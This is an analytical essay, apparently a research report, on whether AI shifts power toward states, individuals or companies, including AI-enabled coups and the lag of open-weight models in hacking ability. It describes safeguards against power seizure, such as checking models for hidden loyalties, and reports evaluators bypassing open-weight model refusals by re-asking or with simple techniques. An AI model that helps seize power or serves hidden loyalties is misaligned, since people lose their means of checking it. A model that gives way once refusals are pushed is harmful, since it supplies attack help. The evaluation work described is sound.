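Two decades before his 2025 article *Ian Bremmer expects the next wave of technological innovation to favour closed political systems*, the political scientist drew a "J-curve" plotting countries' stability against their openness. Closed dictatorships were fairly stable, mature democracies were more stable, and countries in between were fragile. The early internet helped citizens and open systems, but power then moved to whoever held the largest datasets, whether governments or technology companies. Bremmer expects AI to make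 both very closed and very open countries less stable at first, and eventually to favour the closed ones as control of the best models consolidates.

Bremmer makes an exception for a future in which decentralised open-source models come out ahead, and mentions Taiwanese engineers and activists building one on top of the Chinese model DeepSeek. Democracy Digest reports that Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie, who wrote the book *The New Fire*, call the belief that AI will benefit autocracies "too fatalistic". Bremmer's claim also differs from the claim that closed states will become more capable, since a dictatorship can be very stable and still run bad hospitals.

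### What the argument needs

AI can entirely free a ruler from needing other people only if it obeys reliably, the ruler controls those who build it, and it can do physical as well as office work. As of late 2026, these conditions are only partly met.

AI models follow most ordinary instructions, but developers train them to refuse some requests and can't guarantee how they will behave in unfamiliar situations. A coup is a demanding test because it happens once, under conditions that are hard to rehearse. Human soldiers each decide, at least to some degree, whether to obey, whereas copies of one model are likely to respond the same way. A hidden flaw could therefore disable a ruler's whole force at once or give a rival control of it.

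Governments have some leverage over the companies that build AI, but their control is incomplete here too. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* points out that AI increases what a state can do but makes its leader dependent on the companies that supply it. A president who no longer needed 100,000 soldiers might still need a few hundred engineers. A government with enough chips can get around the companies by downloading an open-weight model, then retraining and running it without asking the developer. Open-weight models, which Bremmer hopes will protect citizens, could therefore also free rulers from companies that might refuse to help.

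The condition furthest from being met is that machines can replace people in physical work. Drago and Laine judged in 2025 that capable robots were further away than AI that could do most office jobs. Von Knebel also thinks drones are unlikely to replace all military personnel soon, though the two sources cited for this are from 2010 and 2014. As of late 2026, no government has an army or police force that could operate without large numbers of people, who can still refuse orders.

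Office work is much closer to being automated. AI agents can do much of the reading, drafting and programming in government offices, so officials are the most exposed to replacement of the three groups. A leader could use these agents to replace the staff of an electoral commission or to search for grounds to prosecute opponents, without needing robot soldiers. Checks might come too late. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade while many political institutions continued at their old pace.

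### A stronger state or a captured one

AI could widen the gap by increasing what the state can do, or by reducing the number of people who must agree before the state acts. If a tax office supervised by courts and a legislature uses AI to find hidden income, the state gains power over tax evaders, but no one person gains control of the state. If a president replaces independent election officials with software the president controls, the government may be no better at collecting taxes or running hospitals, but far fewer people can stop the president.

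The two changes can also reinforce each other. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff, and Forethought warns that cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers selectively against opponents. Anyone who wants to seize the state also has more to gain when it is more capable.

If a company executive used AI to seize power, AI would first have narrowed the gap between one private group and the government. After the coup, that group would be the government, and the gap between it and everyone else could be wider than before.

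Forethought's proposed safeguards mainly address capture. They include buying military AI from several independent providers, checking models for hidden loyalties and ensuring that no single person directs enough military AI to stage a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* warns that dividing control works only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery. Even if these safeguards worked perfectly, an elected government with broad support could still use AI to monitor and police its citizens far more closely than before.

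## The case that AI strengthens both, and companies most

A third view is that AI makes both states and individuals more capable, narrowing the gap in some fields and widening it in others. For example, a government could use AI to learn far more about its citizens while a few of those citizens use it to learn how to shut down the country's hospitals. Many who hold this view add that the companies supplying AI gain more than either states or individuals.

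### Two ways out of the corridor

Bullock and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument. One of them, Samuel Hammond, predicted in earlier essays that AI would weaken liberal governments. In their joint paper, they also consider the opposite danger, and describe how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could push a state out of Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor in either direction. They define AGI as AI that outperforms about 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. If people outside government adopt AGI faster than officials do, the state may lose its authority and become what they call an "absent Leviathan". If the state gains AGI's powers without new limits on their use, it may become a "despotic Leviathan".

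Sometimes both sides improve and neither clearly wins. Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race", in which governments use AI to see what people are doing and people use AI to hide it. AI could design financial arrangements that auditors can't follow, and billions of AI agents acting for their users could produce more records than officials can review. Digital payments have already made trade more visible to the authorities and helped shrink black markets in countries such as India, while cryptocurrencies have given money launderers a new tool.

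Strengthening both sides could even be good for liberty, since a state and a society that grow stronger together stay in the corridor where neither dominates the other. But that requires AI to help people organise, not just give lone attackers better tools.

### Three changes inside government

Bullock and colleagues trace AI's effects through the decisions of individual officials, the design of agencies, and how voters tell a government what they want.

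Officials rarely enforce every law every time. American drivers often roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, and the police mostly ignore it even though it is illegal. Tesla's driving software learned to do the same from human drivers, but Tesla had to recall it in 2022 after the road-safety regulator objected. Cheap monitoring could extend this "perfect enforcement" to people, under laws written with some leniency in mind.

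Automation can also lead the state to target the wrong people. The IRS audits a high share of people who claim a tax credit for low earners, partly because their returns are simple enough for an old rules-based program to handle. Black single mothers bear much of the burden. More capable AI could work through the complicated returns of the rich, which would widen the gap between the state and the taxpayers best able to evade taxes.

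Bullock and colleagues expect that when software takes over an agency's routine decisions and few officials deal with the public, control will pass to a very small number of people unless the agency deliberately gives others a say. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes two British failures of this kind. In 2020, after the pandemic stopped school-leaving exams, the government used an algorithm to assign grades. It marked down students from disadvantaged schools because of those schools' past results, and public outcry forced the government to return to teachers' assessments. A fraud-detection system for welfare payments wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims. Claimants had no real way to challenge it because frontline staff also relied on its outputs, and the government paused only parts of it. The students could fight back more easily because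 they were all harmed at once and in public.

Democratic feedback could change if citizens used "digital twins", programs that learn a person's views and answer consultations or even vote on their behalf. Bullock and colleagues think a twin that represented its owner correctly 99% of the time might be a reasonable proxy, but they worry about manipulation and error. Suppose 40 million voters used twins and each twin had a 1% chance of voting wrongly. Random errors would mostly cancel out. But if all the twins ran on the same biased model, 400,000 votes could move in the same direction, and anyone able to alter the model could choose that direction. This failure is still hypothetical, unlike the grading and welfare cases.

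### Destruction and seizure of power

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear in a data centre around 2027. He then lists what a national security adviser should fear. Two of these fears are relevant to the gap between states and individuals: individuals might use some of these geniuses to cause mass destruction, and a government or company might use them to seize power.

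Mass destruction takes both motive and ability, and Amodei thinks the two rarely occur together. Someone skilled enough to release a plague has usually spent years in training and has a career to lose. Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 100 million want to commit mass murder and 10,000 have the skill. If the two traits were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.1. If AI gave everyone the skill, that number would rise to 1,000. If skilled people are less likely than others to want to kill, as Amodei believes, the starting number is below 0.1 and the increase is larger.

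This arithmetic assumes that skill is the only obstacle, but many terrorist plots fail because of problems with materials, nerves or logistics. Amodei raises an objection he considers better, that most disturbed people may lack the patience for a project lasting months. But he calls this "very flimsy protection", since one exception would be enough.

Amodei worries much more about seizure of power. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies. Rivalry between these powers might not protect the people living under them. Several states could each have AI strong enough to deter the others and still use it against their own citizens, who would have no comparable AI.

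The two dangers can also make each other worse. Amodei warns that overreacting to AI-enabled terrorism could lead to a surveillance state. In that case, narrowing the gap between states and individuals in the ability to cause harm would widen the gap in the ability to monitor. We would miss this if we asked only whether states or individuals are ahead.

### Why companies might gain most

A company that runs a model on its own servers decides who can use it and for what. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers choose. Anthropic's filters for blocking answers about biological weapons account for nearly 5% of inference costs on some models. When Amodei described them in January 2026, nothing required companies to keep such filters, and some had none.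 A company could therefore change what millions of people could do by changing its settings. It can also refuse a government, as Anthropic did when it sought limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude.

A company that runs a model can also see what its customers do with it, unless they use it on their own isolated systems. Anthropic publishes figures on Claude's use by industry, task and location almost in real time, and Amodei notes that government statistics on AI adoption lack this detail. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) cites a 2024 report in which OpenAI disclosed that international criminal groups had used language models in cyber operations. OpenAI had earlier declined to publish the size, hardware or training data of GPT-4. In Scott's terms, users are much more legible to the company than the company is to them or to regulators.

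Slow legislation adds to this advantage. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) points out that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from a toy to something that changes the whole policy landscape. Until a law passes, company policy serves as the rule. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI so that safety work could keep up. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asked in reply why the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. The objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because a company that sets the pace of AI affects what every government and individual can do, and the public did not elect its managers.

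Wealth may also bring influence. John D. Rockefeller's fortune equalled about 2% of American national income, a share that would be about $600 billion today. Amodei put Elon Musk's fortune at about $700 billion in January 2026, before most of AI's economic effects. Amodei also worries that data centres now account for so much American growth that the government and the technology companies share an interest in avoiding regulation, and that the companies have become reluctant to criticise the government.

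Still, companies lack courts, armies and the right to tax. The British East India Company, which Singh and Reuel mention as an exception, had a private army and collected taxes, but it held its powers under a royal charter, and the British government took over its territories in 1858. Governments today can withhold chips or electricity. EU law allows fines of up to 6% of a large platform's annual turnover, and Russia banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022.

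Competition limits companies too. If five firms sell similar models and one refuses a customer, the customer can go to another, so the power to refuse is strongest when there are few suppliers or when they agree on whom to refuse. Anyone who can download an equally good open-weight model avoids the supplier's terms and monitoring altogether.

### When companies and states help each other

Singh and Reuel describe four possible effects between states and companies, since each can strengthen or weaken the other. They reject the idea that one side's gain in power must be the other's loss.

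In China, the AI company DeepSeek censors topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, as the law requires. Government services and surveillance systems use its models, and officials present its success as proof that the country can withstand American export controls. In the United States, the Trump administration removed AI rules and backed Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. Meta's platforms weakened both the American and Russian governments. Russian operatives used Facebook to interfere in the 2016 American election, and young Russians used Meta's sites to find news that their government was trying to suppress.

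When a company and a state cooperate, an individual faces the company's technology and the state's legal powers together. A gain for companies can therefore widen the gap between states and individuals, even if the state depends more on its suppliers. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they have no measurements of power. Their cases show that both parties can gain from a deal, but not which gains more, so the claim that companies gain most is still a judgement.

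*The Digital Gorilla* offers a different division, into people, the state, enterprises and AI itself. Its proposal is to treat an AI system as an actor when others must adapt to what it does, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily get around it. The British welfare system arguably met that test. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also distinguish five kinds of power and give an example of how each might shift:

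| Kind of power | Contest | Who gains in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Economic (money and jobs) | Enterprises and people | Enterprises, as automation concentrates resources |
| Epistemic (data and knowledge) | AI and the state | AI, as it analyses data better than officials |
| Narrative (how people interpret events) | AI and people | AI, as synthetic media spread faster than people can respond |
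| Authoritative (accepted right to command) | The state and people | The state, through emergency powers |
| Physical (force and infrastructure) | The state and enterprises | The state, which keeps most means of coercion |

People gain in none of the five. These are illustrations rather than measurements, and the model covers only liberal democracies with market economies. Counting AI as a separate actor can also obscure who owns it. A recommendation system shapes what millions of people read, but the company that runs it can rewrite it or turn it off. If AI's gains belong largely to the companies behind it, companies come out ahead in three rows of the table and states in two. The narrative row is less certain, because anyone can make synthetic media.

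### A position or an evasion?

The claim that AI strengthens both states and individuals is compatible with almost any future unless its supporters specify who gains where. Bullock and colleagues don't estimate how likely either Leviathan is, but their arguments and Amodei's together suggest a testable rule.

Individuals should gain where a lack of knowledge held them back and they need to succeed only once, as in breaking into a poorly defended network. States should gain where results depend on scale, legal access to records and the power to force people to comply, as in surveillance and policing. Companies should gain wherever both individuals and states need a model that only a few suppliers can provide.

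In everyday work, the advantage should go to whoever can reorganise fastest, which often won't be the state. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose AI model identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the department had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings and responded late and inconsistently.

Gains in one field can also cancel gains in another. Better surveillance makes individuals' new ability to cause harm less dangerous if it catches attackers before they act, but if it mostly catches dissidents, the country faces both repression and more capable attackers. Judging the overall gap therefore requires evidence on how the fields interact as well as on each one.

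The three positions differ on six questions that evidence can help answer. The answers to those about models and compute will also largely determine how much power companies keep.

| Point of dispute | The gap narrows if | The gap widens if |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of models | Anyone can soon run models close to the best | The best models stay with a few companies and governments |
| Command of compute | Modest hardware is enough for most purposes | Results depend on data centres that states can buy or commandeer |
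| Cyberattack | Attackers exploit flaws faster than defenders fix them | Defenders fix flaws first, or state hackers gain most |
| Physical force | Cheap drones or pathogens let a few people do great damage | Materials stay hard to get while armies and police automate |
| Surveillance | AI helps people hide or overwhelms officials with data | Governments can obtain the data and make sense of it |
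| Everyday automation | People produce paperwork and persuasion faster than agencies can respond | Agencies automate their own work and keep up |

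## How quickly advanced models become available to anyone

Companies can cut off customers who misuse their closed models, so someone planning something that a company or government would stop needs an open-weight model. How soon that person can use the latest abilities depends on the open-weight lag, which is how long ago a closed model first matched today's best open-weight model. Most estimates of this lag from 2026 fall between three and seven months.

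### Why abilities spread and leaders stay ahead

Training a model to a fixed standard keeps getting cheaper. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy, and by 2021 it cost $5. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use such falls in cost to explain why advanced abilities spread and why the developers with the most money can stay ahead.

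In one model, an investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) computing operations, and f_a converts those operations into performance, so performance is p = f_a(f_h(i)). Better chips improve f_h, and better training methods improve f_a. The number of operations that a dollar of AI hardware could buy doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and the number needed for image classification halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, those rates would cut the cost of reaching a given performance about 160-fold in four years, from $1,000 to about $6, which is close to the actual decline.

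With cheaper training, more people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and any given budget, including the largest, buys better performance (the performance effect). Suppose training a model with a certain ability costs $100 million this year, and that cost falls tenfold every two years. A frontier company can afford the model now, a firm with $1 million can afford it in four years, and a person with $10,000 can in eight. By then, the company's $100 million buys training that would have cost $1 trillion at the start, so the company probably has abilities that nobody else can afford.

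This simple version assumes that budgets stay fixed, that everyone learns of better methods at once, and that people can use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues then drop each assumption. The largest budgets have grown much faster than the rest. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. OpenAI also published GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Both changes increase the leaders' advantage. Releasing a model's weights reduces it, because anyone who downloads the model does not have to pay to train it. In the example, a release would cut the person's wait from eight years to however long the company took to release the weights.

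Leaders also lose their advantage when performance on a task nears its maximum. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now barely improves the results. But in direct contests, a slight edge can decide who wins a lawsuit or profits from a share trade.

### Whether cheap models will converge on the best

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT think diminishing returns will eventually affect language models in general much as a ceiling would. Their paper *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (discussed in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI*, 2026) compares a developer that spends $1,000 on training every year with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its budget by 3.6 every year. Both get better chips and methods as these appear.

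What happens next depends on how compute reduces loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Each tenfold increase in compute removes less loss than the one before. In a made-up example, both models begin with 100 units of avoidable loss. Better chips and methods remove 20% of the cheap model's remaining avoidable loss each year. The richer developer's budget also grows, so its model sheds 35% a year.

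| Year | Cheap model's loss | Leading model's loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 65 | 15 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 51 | 27 | 24 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 33 | 12 | 21 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.3 | 9 | 8 |
| 15 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 3 | 23 |

The MIT researchers find that, with realistic scaling laws, the difference between the two models grows for three or four years and then shrinks. As it shrinks, a user has to read more and more text to tell the models apart, but the ratio between them keeps growing. For drafting a letter, the difference is probably what matters, and a cheap model will do. It's less clear that the difference is what matters when one model has to beat the other.

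The researchers accept that contests may be an exception, since a rival whose compute grows exponentially could keep extending its lead until both sides play almost perfectly. They are also unsure about new training methods, and about models that could acquire skills absent from human text by learning from synthetic data. These exceptions matter a great deal when comparing states with individuals, because hacking is a contest between attacker and defender, and frontier developers already make heavy use of synthetic data.

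Pilz and colleagues predict that the biggest spenders will reach new abilities first and that each ability will then spread. It would count against this prediction if developers with small budgets produced a series of major new abilities, or if an ability stopped getting cheaper to reproduce. The MIT argument implies that a model trained on a fixed budget will eventually come close to the best model, even if spending on the best keeps rising. It would be wrong if the gap were still growing many years from now on tasks with no upper limit on performance. The two predictions agree for the first few years because both allow the leader's advantage to grow. They could also agree later, since Pilz and colleagues accept that steeply diminishing returns would let others catch up.

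The capabilities of the best models haven't levelled off yet. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a general score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Models trained with less compute have still kept up well with leading ones. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took about an eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5. It scored 148 to GPT-5's 150 and came out less than six months later. Epoch calls the GPT-5 compute figure speculative, but the result supports the access effect even if that figure is only roughly right. It is weaker evidence about people with $1,000, because a well-funded company trained the model and gave it away.

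*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap between open and closed models as moving in cycles. A frontier company jumps ahead with a better method, then competitors work out what it did and catch up, partly through distillation. The paper divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model, but three eras are too few to project from. Distillation also requires a better model that someone else has already trained, so a developer that relies on it can follow closely but not lead.

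### How far behind open-weight models are

The most detailed measurements concern hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open and closed models on 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the closed models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open, matched Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months before it.

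AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

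AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026. They gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser and asked it to build a working attack on each. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading US models and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the leading models were able to run any code on the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 was unable to do so in any.

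On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models finished it in six or seven. The network had no defenders and was built with a way in, so these results apply to small, badly protected networks.

Kimi K3 looks much closer to the frontier on general ability, where Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts it only 95 days behind. Its gap in hacking is probably larger because two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen in that ability. A model about three months behind may not have made such a jump yet. Open-weight models then quickly closed part of the gap. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four weeks after Kimi K3 appeared, and it scored 54.4% on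 the same test, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals in Cybersecurity* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models.

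In October 2026 Epoch scored GLM-5.3 at 160 on the cybersecurity version of its index. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Barry uses this comparison to estimate a lag of 6-7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

Studies of general ability measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in different ways. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. Epoch instead averages the gap over every day from January to late May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

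| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | Best on each day | 4 months |
| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | Several | 4–6 months |
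| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | Several | 8–10 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag in open-weight models differ partly because they are measured at different times. The lag is shortest on the day a strong open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day every day until a better one replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind 29 days later. An average over several months is therefore usually longer than the lag measured on release day.

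The estimated lag also depends on the definition of "matching". Epoch's estimate is four months if an open-weight model counts as matching a closed one unless the closed model is statistically significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag rises to six months.

The choice of test may matter more. Open-weight models do worse on private tests, and Epoch thinks this may be because their developers tune them harder for public ones. If so, the longer estimates are a better guide to unfamiliar work. The 17-test study also records a gap only when an open-weight model closes it. *How far behind are open models* explains that Kimi K2.5 therefore appears ten months behind on one test, though it was closer to the frontier than that.

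The evidence is mixed on whether open-weight models lag further in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 had overall abilities like those of GPT-5.2, from six months earlier, and hacking abilities like those of Opus 4.6, from four months earlier. The lag also shows no clear trend over time. AISI saw the lag in hacking shrink between 2025 and mid-2026, whereas Epoch's figure for general ability rose from an average of three months before October 2025 to four in early 2026. A lag of about six months, give or take a few months, is a fair working assumption.

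### What half a year is worth

If the best models gain 14 points a year on an index of general ability, an open-weight model six months behind is 7 points behind. Epoch measured an average gap of 8 points in early 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

If progress speeds up to 28 points a year and the lag stays at six months, the difference doubles to 14 points. To keep it at 7, developers of open-weight models would have to catch up in three months. If progress doubled over the same period, the halving of catch-up times that Cloutier and colleagues describe could therefore leave individuals no closer to the frontier in ability.

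Something like this may be happening in hacking. The best score on Epoch's cybersecurity index rose 14 points in about seven months, from 157 for GPT-5.4 in March to 171 for the leading models in October. GLM-5.3 was 11 points behind the leaders in October. Points on the two indexes may not be equivalent, but a six-month lag means a larger gap in capability when the leading models improve this quickly.

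For defenders preparing for one particular threat, the lag still matters more than the difference, because it sets the length of Toner's adaptation buffer.

### Secret models and removable safeguards

All these lags compare models that researchers could test, but companies often have better ones that they haven't released. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, and an open-weight model matches it six months after that, the open-weight model arrives nine months after the company began using its own.

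Governments can sometimes get access to advanced models before the public does. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Pilz and colleagues point out that a state might steal a closed model's weights, which is much harder for a person working alone.

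Safeguards reduce closed models' lead over open-weight models for criminal use. AISI and CAISI tested the leading US models with their safeguards switched off, a version that the public can't buy. A criminal has to choose between an open-weight model that will help and a closed model that may refuse, so the open-weight model can be the best one available for forbidden work even when it's half a year behind.

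Safeguards on open-weight models give little protection, because anyone with the weights can often train the refusals away. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic bypassed the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose which techniques to test, so there is reason for some caution about the contrast with Claude, but AISI had a similar experience with other open-weight models.

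The tests may also underestimate what a determined group could do with an open-weight model. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the ones it tested, so it thinks its results are slightly too low. A group with time could retrain the model on hacking problems or give it better tools.

### The cost of running them

Anyone who downloads a free model still needs hardware to run it. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on a base model with 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 700 gigabytes of memory, which would require 22 high-end gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would cut this to 11 cards, probably with some loss of quality.

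Most individuals would rent computers instead, which leaves a payment record and gives the hosting company a chance to intervene. Someone who wants to depend on nobody can run a smaller model on their own computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. That person would therefore be a few months further behind the frontier than someone who rents.

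Open-weight models cost less to run. AISI estimated that a network attack using 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other suppliers, so a user might pay more or less.

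Low prices let people try more often, which helps when one success is enough. A model that completes an attack one time in ten, as Kimi K3 did, has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But repetition helps little if the model can't do the task at all, and on a defended network a failed attempt may alert the defenders. States can also buy far more attempts than any individual.

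### Developers can stop releasing weights

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on whether companies keep giving away expensive products, which they can stop doing. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but Epoch lists the company's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through Meta's service. Alibaba has released many open-weight models but kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed.

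Concern about misuse could lead developers to delay the release of more models' weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. The pressure to delay will depend partly on real attacks. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that GLM-5.3 reached Mythos Preview's level without the predicted disaster, but was more nervous about that view by the end of October.

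Raschka's figures suggest that the lag between open-weight models and the frontier depends heavily on a few developers. On 3 December 2026, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, compared with 93 for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese companies had kept their recent models closed and no other country had filled the gap, the lag would have been nearly twice as long. If every developer stopped releasing open-weight models, the lag would grow by a month every month until falling training costs let someone else build and release a better one. People would keep the copies they already had, including those of GLM-5.3.

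## Who owns the computing power and who can command it

A student and an intelligence agency can both download the AI model GLM-5.3, but the agency can run far more copies for longer. Private companies own most of the chips needed to run models at that scale, so a government's advantage depends partly on whether it can make those companies work for it.

### What more copies are worth

AISI estimates that a network attack with GLM-5.2 costs $46 at 2026 prices. To get a sense of the scale, we can assume that any large job costs the same and keeps one copy of the model busy for ten hours.

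OpenAI's spending gives a rough guide to the value of a data centre's computing power. The company had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI. Its 2025 spending was therefore about $9 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, an agency with a 100-megawatt data centre would have computing power worth about $75 million a month.

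| | Person | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per month | $300 | $75 million |
| Large jobs per month | 6 | 1.6 million |
| Copies running at once | 1, for about 65 hours a month | 22,000, day and night |

The ten hours are a guess, but the ratio doesn't depend on them. The agency has 250,000 times as much money to spend, so it can do about 250,000 times as much work.

Extra copies of a model help most when answers are easy to check. Suppose a model finds a usable software flaw once in every 1,000 jobs. In a month, the person has less than a 1% chance of finding one, while the agency can expect about 1,600 from its 1.6 million jobs. A test program can confirm each flaw automatically. If the agency used those jobs to draft budgets instead, no program could pick the best one, so most of the extra drafts would be wasted.

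The agency's advantage also shrinks when it has to protect many networks. A person can use all six jobs on one hospital's network. If the agency must protect 100,000 networks, it has 16 jobs for each, so its lead at that hospital is less than 3 to 1 instead of 250,000 to 1. It can regain some of that lead with fixes that work on many networks at once.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI measures AI computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same amount. The world total had passed 15 million by January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

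Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of Google's share consists of chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The other four rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

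These figures rest on company accounts and analysts' estimates, and Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal criteria. They also describe owners rather than users, and *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. A government that wants to use a closed model may therefore need the cooperation of two companies, one with the model and one with the data centre.

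Governments own very little computing power by comparison. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* covers American cloud companies, Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese customers, but has no separate category for governments. El Capitan, the US government's supercomputer for nuclear weapons research, is one of the world's largest public machines. Its roughly 44,500 chips, each about as fast as an H100 at AI work, provide 0.3% of the world total. Google has more than 80 times as much. A government that wants to run AI on a large scale has to rent computing power, build it or take it.

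### What governments can order

American law gives the government several ways to influence AI companies, but most of them are better for stopping companies from doing something than for getting them to do it.

| Power | Legal basis | Recent use | What the government gets |
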